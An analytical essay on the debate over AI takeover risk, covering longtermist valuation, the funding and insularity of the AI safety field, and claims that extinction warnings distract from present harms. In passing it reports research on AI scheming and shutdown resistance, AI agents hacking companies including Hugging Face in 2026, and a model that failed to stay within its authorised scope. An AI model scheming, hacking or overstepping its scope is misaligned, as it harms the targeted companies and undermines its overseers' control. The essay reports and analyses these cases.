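The case for AI safety that counts only people alive today depends on how much the work can reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so that a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. To save as many, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. Someone who believes that takeover is fairly likely and that research helps might find this plausible. But if the billion dollars cuts the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, it saves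 80 expected lives among the living, far fewer than the health charity. If we also count 10^16 future people, the same cut saves a hundred million expected lives. So someone who still favors AI safety when the achievable reduction is this small is relying on the value of the far future.

Bostrom reached a similar result in 2003. He wrote that if only existing people matter and none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, and preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable to fighting poverty and disease. But he added that if advanced technology might greatly extend our lives, people now living also have a reason to want it soon.

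This complication affects how long a delay in building AI would be justified to reduce extinction risk. About 60 million people die each year, and on the extreme assumption that a well-behaved superhuman AI would immediately end death, each year of delay would lose that many lives. If only people alive today count, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about sixteen months. On Bostrom's total view, the same cut would justify a delay of over ten million years. Two transhumanists could therefore agree about everything AI will do and how likely it is to kill us, yet disagree about whether to slow down or hurry. The one who cared only about living people would want to hurry, which is nearly the reverse of what critics of longtermism might expect.

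*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth after an AI takeover against the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes, and finds that even a low risk is worth paying to reduce. The planner may also care about later generations, so the result doesn't show that the interests of living people alone would justify the spending.

### Brennan's claim that the dispute is about facts

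Brennan argues in Asterisk that values hardly matter to this dispute. People who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial. Almost nobody, Brennan says, has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance because of all the digital minds at stake. Whether you worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether you believe that AI might drive us extinct in thirty years.

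Brennan supports this with Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate for climate change. A longtermist who believed that and saw no larger threats would have to consider banning aeroplanes, at least for a while. Longtermists think other threats are larger, so they don't campaign for a ban. The example works because the threats being compared are all existential. Counting future people multiplies the stakes of each by the same enormous number, so the comparison depends only on the threats' probabilities and the chance of making a difference.

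The cancellation doesn't happen when one danger is existential and the other isn't, as with the takeover and the pathogen. It doesn't happen in Crary's case either, because she cares about the people climate change will kill even if humanity survives. In Brennan's own example, people who aren't longtermists should respond to the same one-in-a-thousand chance by giving climate change only a bit more priority. So Brennan is right about people who consider takeover likely, but wrong to suggest that the philosophy hardly matters. The philosophy matters most to people who put the chance of takeover at a fraction of a per cent, and to anyone choosing between takeover and present harms.

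Very small probabilities create a further problem. Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's claim that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. They compare this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers a quadrillion happy days or more in return for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but a large enough promise outweighs any doubt. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the field ignore risks below a minimum plausibility. Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements regard such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and that most people "get off the crazy train" somewhere, though they struggle to explain why they got off where they did. A minimum would do little to exclude takeover, because most people who worry about it put its probability far above any such cut-off.

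### Whether values distort the probabilities

Valuing the far future can change people's priorities, but the number of people who might live then doesn't affect whether an AI system will try to avoid being switched off. A critic who cites these values to dispute the probability estimates has to show that they distort people's judgement of the facts.

Cremer and Kemp suggest how this might happen. The case for existential risk from AI is speculative, as Ord himself wrote, and they argue that a judgement resting on so much speculation will partly express researchers' "personal preferences, biases, and imagination". Evidence constrains stories about AI less than stories about the climate, so someone looking for a threat that could kill everyone can tell a more complete story about AI. People might also start by thinking that a 1 per cent risk is worth taking seriously and come to think that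 the risk must be higher. This explanation is plausible, but Cremer and Kemp argue for it without testing it.

Cremer and Kemp observed that in 2021 scholars of existential risk were often willing to recommend stopping dangerous research in biology but not in AI. They wondered whether this was because AI, unlike risky experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future. If so, values were affecting what people considered feasible. This explanation is less convincing now that Yudkowsky and others with much the same values call for a halt to AI. The observation also suggested a bias in favour of building AI, which might have made people underestimate the danger.

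The earlier history also gives the critics little support. In 2002 Bostrom already defined existential risk by humanity's lost potential, yet he ranked misuse of nanotechnology above a badly programmed superintelligence. In the 2021 survey of safety and governance researchers, most said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. Neither fact rules out distortion, because the estimates might have started much too high. But if people's values had steadily pushed them towards believing in takeover, these estimates should have risen.

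A better test would compare estimates of the probability of takeover from people who know the same things but have different values. It would have to account for who joins the field, because someone who counts 10^16 future people has reason to work on preventing takeover even at a very low probability, while someone who counts only the living needs a higher one. If values affected only people's choice of work, longtermists in AI safety should therefore give *lower* estimates on average than their non-longtermist colleagues. Higher estimates would be some evidence for the critics that values were affecting the estimates, though people who became convinced of the danger might also have started to care more about the future as a result.

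## How funding, careers and forums sustain the emphasis

Whether someone who fears AI takeover ends up working on it depends not only on her values but also on whether someone introduces her to the problem and pays her to work on it. Scholars in science and technology studies argue that the AI safety community does both so well that its beliefs are now self-sustaining. Good evidence supports this, and a surprising amount of it comes from inside the community, but it is better evidence about who gets attention and money than about whether takeover is likely.

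### Ahmed's study of an epistemic culture

The main academic source is a study of AI safety's epistemic culture by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. It appeared in *First Monday*'s 2024 special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, which also published Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper.

One of the two ideas from social science that Ahmed and colleagues rely on is the epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes a definition of the term as a network of recognised experts with "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge". Ahmed and colleagues use a looser version that doesn't require recognised expertise. They cite Hendrik Schopmans, whose 2022 paper "From Coded Bias to Existential Threat" examines how rival groups of experts frame the dangers of AI. Framing matters because a government that thinks of AI as a source of bias will write different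 laws from one that thinks of it as a threat to human survival.

The other idea, epistemic culture, comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. She compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and found that they had very different everyday ways of turning work into accepted knowledge. Neither term implies that a group is wrong. The scientists who persuaded governments to limit anti-missile defences are a standard example of an epistemic community.

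Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety's culture in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student to show how these fit together. She reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a university group, follows the forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

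They conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. Its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas are influential even where few people have heard of LessWrong. Public criticism has done little to reduce that influence.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the project. Ahmed had noticed a tightly knit group at AI events for years, and became interested in 2022 when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving it large sums. People wearing effective-altruist merchandise would tell her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. People who stay for the community have a reason not to argue too hard with its ideas.

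The study describes the community but doesn't test whether its claims about AI are true. It also deliberately leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics. Without a comparison, readers can't tell which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety and which also occur among, say, cancer researchers. AI ethics might well share some of them. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf called this review supportive and explained that earlier referees had often found the papers too negative about the computing community. Those referees may have been unfair, but critics of AI safety also complain that its work is reviewed by like-minded colleagues.

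### Who pays for AI safety

A few donors have paid for most of the field's growth. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that it has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the funder more credible.

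Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund briefly rivalled it. The Fund opened in February 2022 and by September had committed more than $160 million across AI, pandemics and other causes, but it collapsed with his exchange that November. Some of its money went to people outside the community. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors used grants to buy themselves out of teaching, and saw the money as just another grant.

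*Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that relies on other people's counts, roughly estimates philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024 and the workforce at about 1,100 full-time people in 2025. Coefficient Giving's $205 million over roughly two years averages about $100 million a year. If the two funding figures cover the same kind of work, which is far from certain, this one foundation supplies about four-fifths or more of the philanthropic money. The wiki's total excludes what AI companies spend on safety research.

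A dominant funder can narrow a field without telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose its staff believe misaligned takeover is the largest risk and spend 70 per cent of their budget on it. Applicants soon learn which projects get money, and any mistake in the staff's estimate affects the whole field. If there were instead ten funders of equal size with different views, their mistakes would partly cancel out.

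Personal ties make this harder to judge from outside. Transformer describes the connections around METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models and grew out of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who started that centre after leaving OpenAI, now heads safety at the American government's AI standards body, and his wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. None of this shows that anyone has acted badly, and Transformer's sources mostly thought people handled such conflicts in good faith.

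Ahmed complains that the community lacks a culture of disclosure, and told Hendrix that forum users sometimes advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. But the record is mixed. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed in its public write-up that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Readers might still see these ties as a reason not to make the grant.

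### Who gets hired

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to active recruiting and training, and advises would-be recruiters that "dedication to the cause is critical" because committed people find it easier to inspire others.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked people in the field and promising newcomers to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team was funding, and a quarter named university groups. The funder ran the survey to evaluate its own grants, so it had some reason to hope for high numbers. Even so, the results give critics strong evidence that one donor shapes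 who enters the field.

Recruiting of this kind can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument for takeover risk and 200 find it convincing. If 100 of those 200 go into AI safety, along with ten of the 800 who were unconvinced, 91 per cent of the field's 110 members will believe the argument, although only 20 per cent of the students who heard it did. The next group of students will be told, correctly, that nine out of ten people in the field are worried about takeover.

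Hiring can strengthen the effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes it harder for an outsider with unusual doubts to join than for a friend of a friend.

Employers may also see sceptics as a risk. In 2025 three researchers left the forecasting organisation Epoch AI to start a company that aims to automate work. Some effective altruists concluded that such organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, though they agreed that forecasters need colleagues with different views to counter bias. It is understandable to worry that colleagues will use what they learn to speed up AI, but a forecasting group that hires only people who fear AI will be less able to notice if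 the fear is exaggerated.

Some insiders dislike the recruiting. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* objects to how career advisers steer newcomers into a short list of causes, and argues that most newcomers should not immediately drop the careers they had planned. The list is pandemic safety, AI safety, animal suffering and global poverty, so advisers don't always steer people towards AI. Others have pointed out that many recruiters know little about machine learning, and have more reason to bring people in than to check whether the arguments they use are sound.

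### What gets read

Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. A LessWrong user's vote counts for more if other users have upvoted her earlier writing, so people who have already impressed the community have more say over what everyone else sees first. According to Transformer, a writer must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

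These rules keep out a lot of nonsense, and Transformer praises the forums for quick, detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely match. But members will seldom vote down a mistake that most of them share. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger, himself worried about existential risk, asked non-academic safety researchers why they didn't publish in mainstream venues. One common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Others were that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers or were too busy.

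Speed is a better excuse for skipping peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and overworked referees are passing papers to ChatGPT. The field is therefore giving up a flawed system, but one that would at least make strangers read its papers.

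*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who hoped for talking apes read too much into anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues, quoted in Transformer, warn that people worried about AI may likewise over-interpret "rogue" behaviour, especially as a small and overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and ask for stricter experiments. Of the criticisms of insularity, this one bears most directly on takeover, because experiments on scheming are some of the main evidence that AI systems might resist human control.

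Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limits in some depth. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28 per cent, and no second coder has yet confirmed his readings. Most of the papers were about training methods and safety testing, so they are weak evidence about research on takeover. He also did not code a matching set of ordinary machine-learning papers. A lack of replication is a weakness in both fields, but it would be a sign of insularity only if safety papers were replicated less often.

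### What the prizes asked

A prize can bias a field through the choice of question or through which answers win. The Future Fund's contest was unusually fair about answers. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the Fund's basic assumptions about AI. Some prizes depended on the Fund's own judgement and others on a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

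One of those assumptions was a 15 per cent chance that, if people built AGI by 2070, they would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential. Anyone who moved the estimate below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent could win the top prize. Under Bayes' rule, raising it from 15 to 75 per cent takes evidence that favours the danger by 17 to 1, while lowering it to 3 per cent takes evidence of about 6 to 1 against. So the contest was, if anything, easier for a sceptic to win.

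Nobody won the Fund's prize, because the Fund went bankrupt first. Beckstead pointed entrants to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which had $225,000 in prizes. The six winning essays included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe". These awards are hard to reconcile with the idea that the main funder pays only for alarming work, though they don't show that the essays changed how it spent its money.

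The choice of question is easier to criticise. Sanders, who had co-written an entry on how soon AGI might arrive, complained that five of the six winners wrote about AI risk instead. Every entrant also had to write about AGI in some way, and no one offered a similar $1.5 million prize for showing that work on biased welfare algorithms deserves the money more. A contest like this can correct an estimate of takeover risk, but it also gets hundreds of clever people to spend a few months thinking about takeover, including those who end up arguing against it.

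### Whose forecasts count

Forecasting can bias judgement in a similar way. A grantmaker who wants a probability of takeover asks people who have studied the question, most of whom studied it because they were worried. Their estimate then becomes a reason to fund more work, and the grantees cite it. By the time a politician hears it, it may look like the finding of a whole field. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his AI forums for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings disaster.

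Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers, so a forecaster's reputation on the subject depends for now on what other forecasters think of her. Asking superforecasters helps because they earned their reputations on other subjects, but they earned them on questions that resolved within a few years.

### What happened to two critics

When Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, they wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Many effective altruists who read drafts disagreed politely and helped improve the paper. A minority accused them of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars privately told them that criticising the movement's central figures might cost people grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

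Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified. Their argument hardly depends on the answer, since a scholar who believes that criticism will lose her a grant keeps quiet even if she is wrong. But the story is limited evidence about the focus on takeover. It is the account of two people in a dispute, and their paper mainly attacked the field's values and methods. The paper also came out anyway, and forum users upvoted the post heavily.

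Insiders have since made the charge of insularity themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about what they expect from AI and what their community gets wrong. Their most common complaints were that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026). One of the experts, Daniel Filan of METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

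LessWrong users also argue openly that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, made the world more dangerous by funding OpenAI. But these critics fear takeover even more than Open Philanthropy does. Criticism from people who think takeover is unlikely is rarer on the forums, partly because they seldom visit.

### What safety papers are about

AI safety research looks much less focused on takeover when the forums are left out. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed mainly peer-reviewed work. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from eleven influential papers. After screening, they kept 383.

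Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the type of risk each addressed and found eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails because some of its training data are mislabelled. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system, came sixth. The rarest was undesirable behaviour. It is the type closest to takeover, because their leading examples were papers on whether a system will let people correct it and on what happens when an agent can change its own code. They conclude that AI safety extends ordinary safety engineering, and that defining it by existential risk shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

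Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly explains this result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that cope with outliers, so a search for that word will find many papers by people who don't think of themselves as working on AI safety. The review also excludes LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, as they acknowledge, and people who worry about takeover mostly write there. So the review is good evidence that AI safety is not the preserve of those people, but it can't show that their own interests are broad.

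Both groups can use the same name because "safety" is what *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls a boundary object, a term that different communities share without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used it to cover discrimination, while a 2024 California bill used it mainly for mass casualties and very large financial losses. A funder or legislator who asks for "AI safety" may get either kind of work, depending on which community responds.

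The two groups have also begun to mix. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, maps who writes safety papers with whom and finds that researchers with both academic and company credentials connect the two groups. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. She had compared academics' earlier suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to their religion. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But effective-altruist donors also fund MATS, so many newcomers still arrive through the same few organisations.

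### An ordinary young field?

Most of these habits are common wherever a few donors build a field. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. He complained that the Gates Foundation's money had turned leading malaria scientists into a cartel with an interest in protecting one another's work. Even if he was right and malaria research suffered from a narrow set of ideas, malaria still killed hundreds of thousands of people a year. Similarly, AI safety could have every fault that Ahmed describes and takeover could still be a serious danger.

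Malaria researchers can count deaths, so a bed net that fails will be noticed however close they are to their funder. AI safety researchers can test in a laboratory whether a present-day model resists being switched off, but they can't observe how often superhuman systems take over. The field also recruits people for their concern about a danger, whereas most sciences recruit people for their interest in a subject. Conservation biology also recruits for concern, but conservationists can count the animals. A field that recruits worried people and gets little correction from events needs more outside criticism than others do, but AI safety gets less because of its publishing habits. Its institutions therefore probably inflate its researchers' confidence somewhat, though no one has measured by how much.

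Funding, careers and forums explain the pattern of attention better. In 2021 safety researchers gave several kinds of AI catastrophe similar probabilities, but they mostly discussed misaligned systems taking control. Institutions produce this kind of lag because reading lists, training courses and research teams funded to work on one scenario carry on for years after people's estimates have changed.

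However, money alone can't explain why the worry persists. When Ahmed and her colleagues began their study, she asked them why it would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. FTX then went bankrupt, and the community lost one of its two biggest donors and much of its reputation. Ahmed told Hendrix that by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. It grew partly because Open Philanthropy kept funding it, and partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy and many people who had never received a grant started to worry about AI.

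## Whether takeover warnings distract from present harms and serve AI companies

After ChatGPT appeared, executives at AI companies began to say publicly that AI might kill everyone. Critics in AI ethics found this suspicious. They argue that, whatever the speakers intend, such warnings draw attention away from harms that AI systems already cause and also benefit AI companies, by advertising how powerful their products are and helping to shape the law in the companies' favour.

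Either claim could be true without the other. Stories about extinction might draw attention away from biased software without making any company money, or they might impress investors without making the public any less worried about biased software. Most of these critics write about existential risk in general, so applying their claims to takeover is an inference. It is a small one, because the scenario they usually have in mind is machines escaping human control.

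### The case from AI ethics

In the 2022 WIRED essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru argued that effective altruism's influence on AI research had created a race to build harmful systems. Her complaint is more about what the movement helped to build than about what it warns of. It has some support, since Open Philanthropy helped to fund OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried's companies later put about $500 million into Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

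The distraction claim is much clearer in the reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. Three days later they answered in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They listed three continuing harms that the letter did not address: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread oppression and pollute the information people rely on, and power is concentrating in a few hands. Many safety researchers would share the worry about concentration of power.

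They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to misplace blame. People who believe that a machine has a mind may hold it responsible for harm and forget the company that built it. This could happen even if extinction stories took no attention away from present harms. The question of blame arose again after AI agents hacked several companies' systems in 2026. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that one could blame either an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence across the industry. A company facing a lawsuit would presumably prefer to blame the technology.

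Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, make both claims in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens at Senator Schumer's forum, where guests' estimates of the probability of doom ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call such talk "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and too distracted to see the harm companies are doing with it. They contrast it with the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant and held for eleven hours. Facial recognition software had matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant.

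According to Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna think that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are sincere, while others are engaged in "a running of the con". They also say that people who sell AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing. Warnings of extinction could therefore serve AI companies even if every executive believes them.

The argument of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* depends on AI being much weaker than its makers say. Warning that AI might take over is false advertising if the technology barely works, but if it works well, the warning might be true as well as good advertising. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020 and has not changed since.

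### Testing distraction on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

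Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. In every group of the third study, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three studies. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance, so the last column shows whether each effect survived a correction for multiple testing.

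| What people rated | Study | Effect | Survived correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
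| | Third | +0.11 | No |

If existential warnings distracted people, they should reduce concern about immediate harms. Only one of the measured effects is negative, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on a larger sample. The others are positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from zero. This is decent evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs.

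The study is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, since participants read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately. They could also rate two dangers at nine out of ten without having to choose between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, therefore goes too far in taking the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

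Warnings about extinction may also not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

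### Legislators' time and donors' money

Legislators have to choose which issues to spend time on, unlike people filling in a survey. Suppose a committee would normally hold four hearings on AI, all about present harms. Fear of extinction then makes AI seem so important that the committee holds ten, five of them about extinction. Present harms now get five hearings instead of four, but only half of the hearings instead of all of them. Critics tend to look at the share of hearings about present harms and defenders at the number, so both can describe the committee accurately and still disagree about whether it has been distracted.

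Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into premises. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If it has these effects, people will neglect present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead people to neglect present harms.

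Swoboda and colleagues find most of this argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what we would expect if takeover warnings distracted from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite evidence that funding for AI-ethics organisations continued as worries about extinction spread. They allow for some trade-offs, since a company that removes biased material from its training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

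Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers have some reason to check this analysis carefully. Its main weakness is that ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, so attention to present harms could have held steady or grown and still be lower than it would have been without talk of extinction. A better test would compare legislatures that took up extinction at different times and check whether their work on present harms slowed afterwards.

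According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. In the United States, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI. Time he spends on that threat does leave him less time for issues such as facial recognition. But he has attacked large corporations throughout his career, and a talk from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute is unlikely to have made him forget about them.

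It is also doubtful that the money for AI safety would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. The field's largest funder also pays for work on global health and farm animals. If its staff stopped fearing takeover, they might well spend the money on malaria nets rather than on audits of welfare algorithms, in which case malaria charities would have more reason than AI ethicists to complain that takeover warnings are a distraction.

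### What a company gains from being feared

Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of existential risk could benefit AI companies. It makes their technology sound powerful, which brings good publicity and investment, and it makes their jobs sound important, which helps with recruitment. It also gives executives influence over regulation, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or to rules that cover hypothetical future systems but not today's products. Newspapers gain as well, because frightening stories attract readers. On this account, academics with no stake in any AI company can promote these companies' interests by accident.

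Critics disagree about which rules would suit the companies. Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial's claim that the idea of all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) makes nearly the opposite argument about Anthropic's chief executive. It allows that he may mean well, but argues that the regulation he proposes would benefit Anthropic because newcomers could not afford to comply. A company might want both weak and heavy regulation if the heavy rules applied only to its rivals. But a critic who treats both support for regulation and resistance to it as signs of self-interest needs to say which interest she means.

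Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played the danger down. AI may be an exception, because an AI system that could take over the world could presumably also do useful work such as accounting, whereas making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it a better product. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI that described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates. That description would also suit a prospectus for investors, and Quartz, which counted the phrase twelve times, said the essay also read as a positioning statement.

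If warnings are mainly advertising, we should expect companies to publicize vague future dangers and play down specific present ones. In a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But the allegation fits the critics' view at least as well, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed a public warning about extinction in 2023.

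An AI company also has a reason to prefer stories about takeover to stories about concentration of power, because it may be the villain in the latter. Amodei's January essay fits this theory poorly, because it names AI companies among those who might seize power.

### Words in 2023, conduct in 2026

The early endorsements required very little of the companies. In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi 2023). The statement did not commit them to any action. Elon Musk had signed the pause letter in March, four months before he announced his own AI company. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the letter. Margaret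 Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that the letter presented a story about AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI".

By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His resignation makes it unlikely that he meant his warnings to promote Google's products.

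The companies' conduct in 2026 is harder to dismiss. In June Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* were not convinced. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed its work and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a system for success. It restarted that run in late August, but in September the Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

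In the middle of this, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with other countries, including China. Anthropic committed to the first. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* explains that he wants capabilities to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but does not want development to stop.

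The table compares what three readings of the companies' warnings would lead us to expect.

| Conduct | If warnings are advertising | If they are a bid for favourable rules | If the worry is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a sentence about extinction | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Asking for rules that bind every leading company | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Pausing training alone | Only if brief and public | Surprising | Expected |
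| Shelving a planned release | Surprising | Surprising | Expected |
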